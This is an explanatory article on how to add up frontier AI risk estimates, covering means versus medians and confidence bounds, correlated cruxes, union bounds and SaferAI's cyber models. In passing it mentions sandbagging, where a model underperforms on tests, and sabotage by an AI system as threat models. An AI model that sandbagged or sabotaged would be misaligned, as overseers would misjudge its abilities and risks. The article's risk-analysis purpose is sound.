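# When correlated uncertainty matters for summed AI risk estimates, and when it does not

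## What does it mean to add up AI risk estimates?

Risk aggregation means combining separate risk estimates into one judgement about a whole system. In artificial intelligence, it concerns the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and the regulators who oversee them. Such a company may have one estimate of the chance that its system helps somebody make a biological weapon, another of the chance that it enables a crippling cyberattack, and more for other routes to disaster. Whether the sum of these estimates means anything depends on what kind of figure each one is and, for some kinds, on whether one mistaken assumption could underlie several of them.

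### Safety cases and threat models

A developer can set out such estimates in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Each one has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The objective is typically a risk threshold. In the paper's sketch, the risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million.

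Nobody can directly test the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore breaks it into narrower claims, for example that the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the company's servers, or that the system will not develop weapons of mass destruction. Each claim is based on a threat model, which describes one route from an AI system to serious harm. In its older cybersecurity use, the term covers threats to a computer system rather than from one. AI developers also organise their work around threat models. For example, OpenAI has committed to maintaining one for each category of capability that it tracks, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review.

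### Why anyone would add the risks

Anyone who sets a limit on total risk needs an estimate of the total to compare with it. Clymer and colleagues require the probability of catastrophe over a deployment period to fall below a threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. If a developer identifies ten threat models and estimates the risk from each at 0.05%, each is below the limit, but together they add up to 0.5%, five times the limit.

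*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, and likens it to a budget. A developer that wants to improve its system's coding ability might allot more of the budget to cyber-misuse, leaving less for everything else. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the same idea to the parts of a system, adding allowances for datasets, hardware and models to get a total budget. Similarly, nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's total core damage frequency by adding the frequencies from each group of accident sequences, as described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*.

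Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that AI developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often aggregate them only implicitly or not at all. One available tool for aggregating risks is the workbook from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which produces a report card with aggregated estimates from all the risks an assessor has considered.

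Adding AI risk estimates makes sense only if they refer to the same period and to harms of comparable size. A 1% chance of a costly data breach and a 1% chance of a pandemic do not make a 2% chance of any particular harm. Some aggregation methods weight unequal harms, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt that economic damage, deaths and rights violations share a scale at all. The threat models should also not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call for mutually exclusive categories of scenario, so that no event is counted twice, and add an "other" category for scenarios the analysts failed to think of. Without that category, the sum covers only the listed threat models.

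Some limits call for no addition. Buhl and colleagues allow for safety cases whose objectives cover a few key domains instead of global risk, and a regulator could set a separate ceiling for each. Where the limit does apply to the whole, write $R_i$ for the risk from threat model $i$, in other words the probability that it leads to catastrophe within a year. With $n$ threat models, total risk is then

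$$T = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n.$$

The sum $T$ exceeds the probability of at least one catastrophe whenever two could occur in the same year. For two independent risks of 2%, the sum is 4% and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.96%. The gap is usually small at the risk levels that safety cases deal with.

### Two layers of uncertainty

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. So does a coin drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The uncertainty about the fair coin lies entirely in the toss, while the uncertainty about the coin from the bag lies entirely in which kind it is, and one toss removes that uncertainty permanently.

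Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. In the NRC lecture's example of a safety relief valve, the number of times the valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, and the true value of its failure rate is epistemic. More evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty but, within the model, not aleatory uncertainty. For an AI threat model with an annual catastrophe probability of, say, 2%, the aleatory uncertainty is about whether a catastrophe happens this year. The epistemic uncertainty is about whether that probability is 2%, 0.1%, or something else. Each $R_i$ is therefore an uncertain quantity with a range of possible values.

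Kaplan and Garrick make sense of the "true" probability of an event that has never occurred by giving the two layers different names. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, which may be only a thought experiment, and a probability is a degree of belief. An annual risk of 2% then means that a catastrophe would occur in about one in fifty of many imagined years run under the same conditions, and an analyst can hold degrees of belief about that frequency. The analyst partly chooses where to draw the line between the layers. Whether a crack spreads through a weld is random if the analyst picks welds from a population, but merely unknown if the question is about one particular weld that somebody could inspect.

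*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which the NRC published for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of nuclear plants, distinguishes three sources of epistemic uncertainty. An analyst may not know a number in the model (parameter uncertainty), may have the wrong model (model uncertainty), or may have left something out (completeness uncertainty). Nuclear analysts routinely put distributions on parameters but rarely on models. According to the NRC lecture, they typically handle model uncertainty by agreeing on a consensus model or by testing how much the answer changes under another one. Doing the same for AI would leave out a good deal of the uncertainty, because doubts about models may well be larger there than doubts about parameters.

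### What a single figure may stand for

Risk reports often give one number per threat model, although the underlying analysis produced a range. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 study, broke each attack scenario into steps and obtained estimates of how much AI would help at each one. For one scenario, the estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert judgement. The researchers then fitted distributions to the estimates and repeatedly drew random samples from them to produce a distribution of overall risk for the scenario. To report a single figure, someone has to choose how to summarise that distribution.

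One choice is the mean, or expected risk, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the risk is as likely to exceed as to fall below. A confidence bound is a value near the top of the range that the analyst claims, with perhaps 95% confidence, the risk does not exceed. A reader can't tell which of these an unlabelled estimate is, and they can differ widely when a distribution has a long upper end. In an example from the NRC lecture, engineers compared a formula for the speed of fire along a cable with experiments. The factor by which the formula was off had a median of 14.8, a mean of 18.6 and a 95th percentile of 56.9.

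The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues report, accepts risk estimates as distributions, numerical ranges, or labels such as "moderate" and "critical". Labels are useful when the evidence is thin because they avoid unjustified precision, but they can't be added. Four risks that are each "low" may or may not be low in total, and finding out requires the numbers behind the labels. Kaplan and Garrick think a single number is also inadequate, and that conveying a risk takes a whole family of curves. That is hard to dispute as a description of risk, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy a system, and often does so by comparing one number with another.

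The confidence bound causes the most trouble of these summaries because statisticians disagree about what "95% confidence" means. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help past a safeguard, and all of them fail. A standard calculation gives about 1% as a 95% upper bound on the success rate, because if the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Frequentists treat the true rate as a fixed number with no probability attached, so for them the 95% describes the procedure. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate. A Bayesian instead reads the statement as a 95% degree of belief that this particular rate is below 1%, which requires a starting belief about the rate. If she starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, her bound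 is also about 1%, but a more pessimistic starting belief would give a higher one.

The frequentist and Bayesian readings often give similar numbers for a test with many trials. But a claim of 95% confidence that the annual risk of an AI-enabled pandemic is below some value rests largely on judgement, and there is no series of trials for the frequentist reading to refer to. The Bayesian reading is the natural one for such a claim. Unlike the frequentist reading, it also lets an analyst give a probability that an assumption is false.

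### Cruxes, and what correlation means here

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert's calculated probability of a disaster assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a flaw, the true probability could be quite different. They regard the estimate as suspect when the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability. A crux is an uncertain assumption like this that a risk estimate depends on.

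Clymer and colleagues describe inability arguments, in which a developer argues that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer typically gives the system test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, trains it to do its best at them, and shows that it still fails. The argument assumes that the training brought out whatever ability the system had. If it did not, the system may be more capable than it looked. This assumption is a shared crux if the developer used the same method to estimate the risks from biology, hacking and escape from the company's servers, because all three estimates are too low if it is wrong.

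This is what it means for epistemic uncertainties to be correlated: news that one risk is higher than expected would be a reason to raise the estimate for another. The usual measure is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where the covariance in the numerator is the average product of the two risks' deviations from their means, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are their standard deviations. The result is 0 for independent risks and 1 for risks that rise and fall in strict proportion. In the nuclear industry the usual term is state-of-knowledge correlation, though a report by EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, also records the name "epistemic correlation".

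Correlation between epistemic uncertainties is a link between the mistakes that analysts may have made, and it can exist even when no event influences another. It is easy to confuse with a causal link between events, which can exist even if everybody knows the exact size of both risks. For example, thieves who steal a model's weights might use them in a biological attack, so the theft would make the attack more likely. One event can also make another less likely. Clymer and colleagues reject a formula that treats each AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe as independent, partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt would tighten its controls against the next.

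### An example with four threat models

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A developer has four threat models: help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, theft of the model's weights, and sabotage by the AI system itself. Assume that the four catastrophes would be equally severe and that none would cause or prevent another. Each risk estimate depends on a crux, an assumption that the developer believes but cannot prove.

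| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of catastrophe from each threat model if its crux holds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same if its crux fails | 2% | 2% |
| Probability that a given crux fails | 4% | 4% |
| Cruxes | four, independent of one another | one, shared by all four threat models |

In version A, each estimate depends on a different assumption that could be wrong. The biological estimate might assume that skilled laboratory work remains a bottleneck, and the cyber estimate that power grid operators fix known flaws quickly. An error in one assumption doesn't make an error in the other more likely. In version B, all four estimates assume that the developer's tests revealed the system's full abilities, so the four risks are either all 0.1% or all 2%, and the correlation between any two of them is exactly 1.

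You couldn't tell the versions apart by looking at one threat model alone, but they differ in what we could learn from a disaster. If the cyberattack happened, the probability that its crux had failed would jump from 4% to about 45%. In version B, the estimates for the other three threat models would jump too, even though the attack did nothing to cause those catastrophes. In version A, those estimates would not change.

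The developer adds the four risks and reports the total to a regulator, perhaps as a mean, a median or a 95% bound. Which of these summaries differ between version A and version B?

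## Why do expected risks add whatever the correlation?

Expected total risk is 0.704% a year in both versions, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means however the terms depend on one another. Mathematicians call this linearity of expectation. The proof takes a few lines and shows why correlation doesn't affect the mean.

### The proof

Take two uncertain risks, $X$ and $Y$, each with only a few possible values. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that $X$ equals $x$ and $Y$ equals $y$ at the same time. These joint probabilities contain everything there is to know about how the two risks depend on each other. To find the mean of $X+Y$, multiply each possible total by its probability and add up the results:

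$$E[X+Y] = \sum_x \sum_y (x+y)\,p(x,y) = \sum_x x \sum_y p(x,y) + \sum_y y \sum_x p(x,y).$$

The inner sum $\sum_y p(x,y)$ runs over every value $Y$ might have while $X$ stays at $x$, so it is simply the overall probability that $X = x$. The joint probabilities disappear at this step, and any dependence disappears with them. What remains is

$$\sum_x x\,P(X=x) + \sum_y y\,P(Y=y) = E[X] + E[Y].$$

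The proof never assumes that $p(x,y)$ equals $P(X=x)\,P(Y=y)$, which is what independence would mean.

Two of the developer's four threat models are enough to show this numerically. Each risk is either low (0.1%) or high (2%), with a 4% probability of being high.

| Risks of the two threat models | Sum of the two | Probability in version A | Probability in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.2% | 92.16% | 96% |
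| First high, second low | 2.1% | 3.84% | 0% |
| First low, second high | 2.1% | 3.84% | 0% |
| Both high | 4% | 0.16% | 4% |

The mean of the sum is 0.352% in both versions. Sharing the crux makes it 25 times as likely that both risks are high, but it also rules out the cases in which only one is high. Each risk is still high 4% of the time, so its mean is unchanged, and the mean of the sum depends only on the two individual means.

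The result extends to four threat models because their expected risks can be added one at a time. Each has an expected risk of 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.176%, so the total is 0.704%. The developer doesn't need to estimate the correlations, which would be hard because there are six pairs of threat models and little evidence about any of them.

The means must all come from a single set of beliefs. If an optimist supplies the biological estimate and a pessimist supplies the cyber estimate, the sum is not the total risk that either of them expects.

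### What the sum measures

The sum of the expected risks is the expected number of catastrophes. For one threat model, this equals the probability of a catastrophe, since the count is either 0 or 1. For all four together, it is 0.00704 a year, or about seven catastrophes in a thousand imagined years. Over 150 years at the same rate, it would be about 1.06, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

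If the catastrophes are unequal, the developer can weight each term by its severity and add up the expected harm. Suppose the biological attack would kill 100,000 people and the cyberattack 1,000. At 0.176% each, they contribute 176 and about 1.8 expected deaths a year. This works if the severities are fixed numbers. If severity is itself uncertain, and likely to be worse in the same circumstances that make the attack more probable, then multiplying mean probability by mean severity gives the wrong answer. The same problem applies to products in general, as explained below.

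Many safety limits refer instead to the probability of at least one catastrophe. This probability is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, however the catastrophes depend on each other, because the number of catastrophes is at least 1 whenever any occurs. This result is called the union bound. A developer whose expected total is below such a limit therefore meets it.

Unlike the sum, this probability does depend on the correlation. For two threat models whose catastrophes occur independently once the sizes of the risks are known, it is

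$$E[R_1 + R_2 - R_1R_2] = E[R_1] + E[R_2] - E[R_1R_2].$$

The last term corrects for years with two catastrophes. It is more than five times as large in version B, where both risks are high together, so version B has the *lower* probability of at least one catastrophe. Over a single year the difference hardly matters, but it grows with exposure:

| | One year | 20 years, cruxes redrawn every year | 20 years, cruxes fixed |
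|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected risks | 0.704% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| At least one catastrophe, version A | 0.702% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| At least one catastrophe, version B | 0.694% | 13.0% | 10.6% |

In the middle column, whether each crux holds is redrawn every year, as it might be if the developer replaced its system and its tests annually. In the last column, a crux that fails in the first year fails in all twenty. This is closer to what happens with real mistakes, at least until someone notices them. If the shared crux fails for all twenty years, the developer should expect 1.6 catastrophes over that period, with about an 80% chance of at least one. The sum is larger than the probability because it also counts catastrophes after the first.

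The sum is the right measure if catastrophes after the first would add to the harm, but it overstates the danger if the first would end the deployment and so prevent any others.

### Medians and best guesses

Linearity holds for means, but many figures in risk reports look like means and aren't. In the example, each risk has a 96% chance of being 0.1%, so its median is 0.1%. The four medians add up to 0.4%, little more than half the expected total.

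The shortfall can be much larger. If a failed crux meant a 20% annual risk instead of 2%, the expected total would rise to about 3.6%. The medians would still add up to 0.4%, because a median doesn't depend on how bad the worst possibilities are.

The sum of medians may not equal the median of the total either. The two happen to be equal in both versions of the example with four threat models. With twenty threat models of the same kind, the medians add up to 2%. If all twenty share one crux, the median of the total is also 2%. But if each has its own crux, the chance that all twenty hold is 44%, and the median of the total is 3.9%. So anyone who adds medians or 95% bounds has to take correlation into account.

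An expert's best guess raises a similar difficulty because people tend to give the value they consider most likely, known as the mode. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, deal with this by also asking for the lowest and highest plausible values and how confident the expert is in that range. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they fit a distribution with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$. Its mean is

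$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

An expert's fitted distribution that runs from 2 to 198 attackers, with 10 the most likely number, therefore has a mean of 40. Using the most likely number instead would understate the mean by a factor of four.

Long upper tails are common in risk estimates. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, notes that the mean in nuclear risk studies usually lies at a high percentile of the distribution. In the four-threat example, each risk has a 96% chance of being below its mean. Only the mean can go into an expected total, so a developer would report 0.176% for a risk that is probably 0.1%, though this may seem odd.

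### When a single risk is a product

Estimates for one threat model often come from multiplication. An attacker has to get past several obstacles, so the analyst estimates the chance of getting past each one and multiplies. Here correlation matters even if the only goal is a mean, because

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Suppose a dangerous request succeeds only if it gets past two safeguards, one that screens users' questions and another that screens the system's answers. The developer built both the same way, and they have the same unknown failure rate. She thinks that rate is 1% with probability 0.9, and 50% with probability 0.1 because attackers may have found a trick that often defeats this kind of safeguard. Given the failure rate, the two safeguards fail independently.

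The chance that a request gets past both safeguards is 0.01% if each fails 1% of the time, and 25% if each fails 50% of the time. The mean chance is therefore 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten case in which both safeguards are weak. Squaring the mean failure rate, which is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, gives only 0.35%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

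Suppose four threat models each depend on a pair of safeguards like this, and an attacker makes one attempt at each. Adding four figures of 0.35% gives 1.4 expected breaches per hundred such rounds, but the correct number is 10. The addition is valid, but each figure was already too low. A covariance can also be negative, and then the product of the means is too high. That might happen if heavy attack traffic made defenders more alert, so that the success rate fell as the number of attempts rose.

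Deng uses Jensen's inequality to explain why sums and products differ. If a formula is linear, as a sum is, putting in the mean inputs gives the mean output. A product that includes the same uncertain rate twice squares that rate. Squares curve upwards, so high values of the rate raise the result by more than low values reduce it, and the mean of the square exceeds the square of the mean by the rate's variance.

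Nuclear engineers know this effect of state-of-knowledge correlation well. Valves in nuclear plants rarely fail, so analysts pool the records of many similar valves and apply one estimate to all of them. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for every valve. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, warns that ignoring the correlation leads analysts to underestimate the mean risk and the uncertainty around it. Ignoring it can also lead them to leave out risks that matter, because they keep the calculation manageable by discarding combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is negligible, and some of those would not have looked negligible with the correlation included.

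Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, worked out how large the error can be. They compare the true mean for $n$ components that share one uncertain failure probability with the result of multiplying the separate means. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be wrong by a large factor, the ratio is

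$$\frac{E[X^n]}{E[X]^n} = e^{\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the failure probability. Engineers usually express $\sigma$ through an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. With two components, the true mean is 2.6 times the naive figure for an error factor of 5, and 7.1 times for an error factor of 10. With three components the ratios are about 18 and 357.

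The result for three components also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Song and Kim repeated the analysis using a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. The result for two components stays the same, because the error depends only on the mean and variance. For three, their formula gives about 11 and 94 instead of 18 and 357. Someone who knows the mean and variance of a shared failure rate, but little about its tail, therefore can't estimate very precisely how often three safeguards would fail together.

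These ratios are for single combinations of failures. For whole plants, Choi cites an EPRI report that found very small differences between multiplying means and running a simulation that included the correlation. He gives two reasons. Many unrelated contributors make up a plant's total core damage frequency, and only some of them involve correlated components. Operators also gather data on their own plant, so they rely less on pooled estimates.

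Neither reason applies easily to AI. A single assumption about a developer's tests can affect every threat model and several steps within each one, and no developer has years of records of its own catastrophes. Yet Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities they combine.

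Under the EPRI guidance that Choi quotes, the analyst can multiply the means if none of the combinations of failures that dominate the total contains correlated events. Otherwise the analyst should run a simulation that represents the correlation. In the safeguards example, each run would draw one failure rate and use it for both safeguards, because drawing separate rates would reproduce the error. The simulation also needs enough runs to capture the rare high values. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, Deng calculates that estimating the mean to within 2% at 90% confidence takes about 170,000 samples.

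### Estimates that assume the tests worked

A risk estimate may be a genuine mean and still leave something out, if the analyst calculated it on the assumption that the safety tests were valid. The full expected risk is

$$E[R] = P(\text{valid})\,E[R \mid \text{valid}] + P(\text{invalid})\,E[R \mid \text{invalid}],$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". An analyst who takes the tests at face value reports only $E[R \mid \text{valid}]$. In the four-threat example, that is 0.1% for each threat model and 0.4% in total. The missing 0.304 percentage points come from the 4% chance, for each threat model, that its crux fails and its risk is 1.9 points higher.

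The developer leaves out the same amount of expected risk in versions A and B. The shared crux in version B affects only how she might correct the omission. In version A she has to investigate four separate assumptions, whereas in version B a better estimate of the chance that one assumption is false would correct all four figures. The formula also applies to doubts about an entire argument, like those that Ord and colleagues raised, although $E[R \mid \text{invalid}]$ is then much harder to estimate.

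Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate evaluations of what an AI system can do. Testers may fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system may perform below its true ability in a test, known as sandbagging. Murray and colleagues call such under-elicitation a "massive common cause of underestimation" that affects all their risk models, and expect that its estimated probability would influence the results more than any other parameter.

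Under-elicitation also distorts the products inside each model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is more capable than its tests showed, and that the extra capability would double the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Risk would then be eight times the reported figure, which makes expected risk 1.7 times that figure. An analyst who raised each factor separately by the expected 10% would get only 1.33 times the reported figure.

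### SaferAI's cyber models

All these problems arise in the cyberattack models built by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They define risk as expected annual economic damage in dollars.

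That definition is the right one for adding, because nine expected values in the same currency sum to the expected damage from all nine scenarios, however closely the scenarios are related. These scenarios are closely related, since the researchers infer AI's effect in each from scores on one or both of the same two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench. If high scores turned out to mean less for real attacks than the estimates assume, several of the nine figures would probably be too high together, but it would still be valid to add them.

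The choice of summary statistic matters more than the correlation. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, human experts' estimates produced a distribution so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. SaferAI has published charts of the median annual damage in this scenario. Adding medians like these across scenarios would leave out much of the expected damage.

The paper's main charts show the mean damage with AI divided by the mean damage without it. These ratios don't add either. A scenario whose damage triples from $10 million adds $20 million to the total, while one whose damage grows by a tenth from $1 billion adds $100 million, so the total has to be calculated from the dollar figures.

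Independence matters inside each scenario, and the researchers do not simply treat the four factors as independent. In each run of the simulation, they draw every factor from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 10% success rate, and another expects 100 attackers with a 40% success rate. Drawing from one expert at a time gives 1 or 40 successes, for a mean of 20.5. If the researchers mixed the experts' answers at random, the mean would be 13.75, because they would often pair one expert's low number with the other's high one.

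Murray and colleagues' method captures the correlation that arises because some experts are more pessimistic than others about everything. The researchers also ask for the probability of each attack step given that the previous one succeeded, so the step probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps depend on each other. They say that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success within a single expert's uncertainty, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. If so, the estimate of expected damage in each scenario is too low, and so is the sum.

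The source of the estimates also affects the sum. Human experts assessed the effect of AI only in the small-business ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. When both methods were used on the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the model's estimates are similarly low for the other scenarios, eight of the nine figures are too low. Linearity doesn't correct this, because adding the estimates also adds their biases.

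Some of the results show how sensitive a mean is to the upper end of a range. In the models, access to the best AI systems of late 2025 *reduces* the expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. This is partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. But it also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same. The researchers add that asking people for a mean and a range may miss rare, extremely costly attacks, and recommend modelling those separately.

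Two of the models' assumptions raise the estimates: that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their own methods in response. There is no good reason to think that these errors cancel out the ones that make the estimates too low.

Before adding the nine figures, someone would also have to check for overlap. One scenario concerns criminals who steal login details and sell them to other attackers. Most of the harm comes when a buyer uses the details, so the researchers included the cost of the resulting ransomware attacks. Two other scenarios are about ransomware, and a total could count some of the same attacks twice. The researchers suggest using the output of the credential-theft model as an input to a ransomware model.

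Even without overlap, the sum would cover only nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues would like a total risk figure that decision-makers could compare with a risk tolerance, but found that experts could make credible estimates only for narrowly specified scenarios. Covering more of the risk at the same level of detail would require many more models.

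## Why do bounds held at a confidence level not add?

A 95% bound on a risk $R$ is a quantile: the lowest value that the risk has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. In symbols,

$$q_{0.95}(R) = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge 0.95\}.$$

A 95% bound is a quantile, as is the median (the 50% quantile), and bounds fail to add for the same reason that medians do. In the four-threat example, each risk has a 96% chance of being 0.1%, so its 95% bound is 0.1%, and the four bounds sum to 0.4%. If each estimate depends on its own crux, as in version A, total risk stays within 0.4% only when all four cruxes hold, which has probability $0.96^4$, or 84.9%. The chance of exceeding 0.4% is therefore 15.1%, about three times the 5% that a developer implies by claiming 95% confidence in that figure. The correct 95% bound on the total is 2.3%, which is the total when exactly one crux fails.

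The 0.4% figure is even below the expected total of 0.704%. Four upper bounds can add up to less than the average because a 95% bound, like a median, doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are. Each crux has a 4% chance of failing, which is within the 5% that the bound leaves out. With four separate cruxes, the chance that at least one fails is 15.1%, which is more than 5%. Version B has only one crux, with a 4% chance of failing, so there 0.4% really is a 95% bound.

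### Splitting the doubt

The developer can get a valid bound on the total without knowing anything about the correlations. Suppose she has a bound $b_i$ on each risk, with doubt $a_i$, meaning that the risk exceeds $b_i$ with probability at most $a_i$. If the total exceeds the sum of the bounds, at least one risk must exceed its own bound. The union bound then gives

$$P\Big(T > \sum_i b_i\Big) \le P(\text{some } R_i > b_i) \le \sum_i a_i.$$

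So if all $n$ bounds have the same doubt $a$, their sum is a bound on the total with doubt at most $na$. The sum of four 95% bounds, for example, always holds with at least 80% confidence. To guarantee 95% confidence in the total, the developer has to divide the 5% of doubt among the threat models.

| Number of threat models | Confidence guaranteed when 95% bounds are added | Confidence needed in each bound to guarantee 95% for the total |
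|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 98.75% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 99.75% |

This guarantee can make the total much higher than necessary. In the four-threat example, the 98.75% bound on each risk is 2%, because the 4% chance of a failed crux exceeds the 1.25% that the bound can leave out, and the total is 8%. The developer can lower the total by splitting the 5% doubt unequally. Assigning 4 percentage points to one threat model keeps its bound at 0.1%, and dividing the last point among the other three gives them bounds of 2% each. The total is then 6.1%, still far above the 2.3% that is correct if the cruxes are independent.

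Raising the confidence level increases the bound less for smoother distributions. If each risk is lognormal with an error factor of 10, going from 95% to 98.75% confidence multiplies its bound by 2.3, and going from 95% to 99.5% multiplies it by 3.7.

A more serious difficulty is that higher confidence levels rely more on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, calculate that for one long-tailed lognormal distribution, a bank would need about 141,000 recorded losses to estimate a 99.9% bound directly from its data with 10% accuracy. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the bound.

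*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) quotes a former employee of the British bank HBOS on the same problem. An outside adviser had estimated that an event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank rejected this estimate and, as the employee remembered it, submitted once in 10,000 years instead. The event happened a year and a half later. Someone who gives a 99.5% bound on the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic has even less evidence than the bank had.

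### When the sum is too high

Adding bounds can also overstate the total. Suppose the developer tests her safeguards 3,000 times for each of the four threat models, and no attempt gets through. By the same calculation as for 300 clean tests, the 95% bound on each failure rate is about 0.1%. Adding the four bounds gives about 0.4%.

But if luck in one set of tests has nothing to do with luck in another, the 95% bound on the sum of the four rates is also about 0.1%. Call the rates $p_1$ to $p_4$ and their sum $s$. The probability that all 12,000 tests come out clean is

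$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{3000} \le e^{-3000(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4)} = e^{-3000s},$$

because $1-p$ is never more than $e^{-p}$. The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the rates, and it equals 5% when

$$s = \frac{\ln 20}{3000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If the sum were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The tests can be sorted into 3,000 rounds, each with one attempt per threat model. For small rates, the chance that a round contains a failure is almost exactly the sum of the four rates. None of the 3,000 rounds contained a failure, so the bound on that chance is 0.1%, the same as the bound on each rate. The sum would be 0.4% if each rate were at its own bound. In that case, each of the four separate sets of tests would have had a one-in-twenty chance of producing no failures, and the chance of all four doing so would have been one in 160,000.

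This is the frequentist calculation. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of the *sum* as equally likely gets the same answer. If she instead treats all values of each rate as equally likely, independently of the others, her 95% bound on the sum is about 0.26%. This is well below 0.4%, even though her starting belief is more pessimistic than it looks. A very small total would require all four rates to be very small at once, which she considers improbable before any testing.

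The joint bound is not as far below the sum of the separate bounds if one threat model matters much more than the others. Suppose attackers will make ten attempts a year on the first safeguard and one on each of the rest. The expected number of breaches is $10p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$. The tests limit the sum of the rates to 0.1%, but the first safeguard might account for all of it, so the joint bound is 0.01 breaches a year. Adding the separate bounds would give 0.013.

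### Doubt that more tests cannot reduce

The calculation above covers only sampling error, the luck of which attempts succeeded. It assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. Sampling errors are independent when the developer runs separate tests for each threat model, but doubt about that assumption may apply to all the tests at once. If the same team ran all four sets of tests and didn't know about a trick that attackers will discover, all four failure rates could be far higher than they seemed. Another 100,000 tests by the same team would not reveal this. Murray and colleagues raise a doubt of this kind when they worry about under-elicitation.

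The developer can use the union bound again to combine the two kinds of doubt. Say she thinks there is a 4% chance that the whole testing method is invalid, and has no idea what the failure rates would be in that case. A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error, so she has 1% left for sampling error. With 3,000 clean tests per threat model, the 99% bound on the sum of the rates is $\ln 100 / 3000$, or 0.15%. This is also her 95% bound once she allows for the chance that the method is invalid.

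Ten times as many tests would reduce the bound to 0.015%. But if the chance of invalid tests were 6%, no number of clean tests would give her a useful 95% bound, because that chance alone would exceed the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

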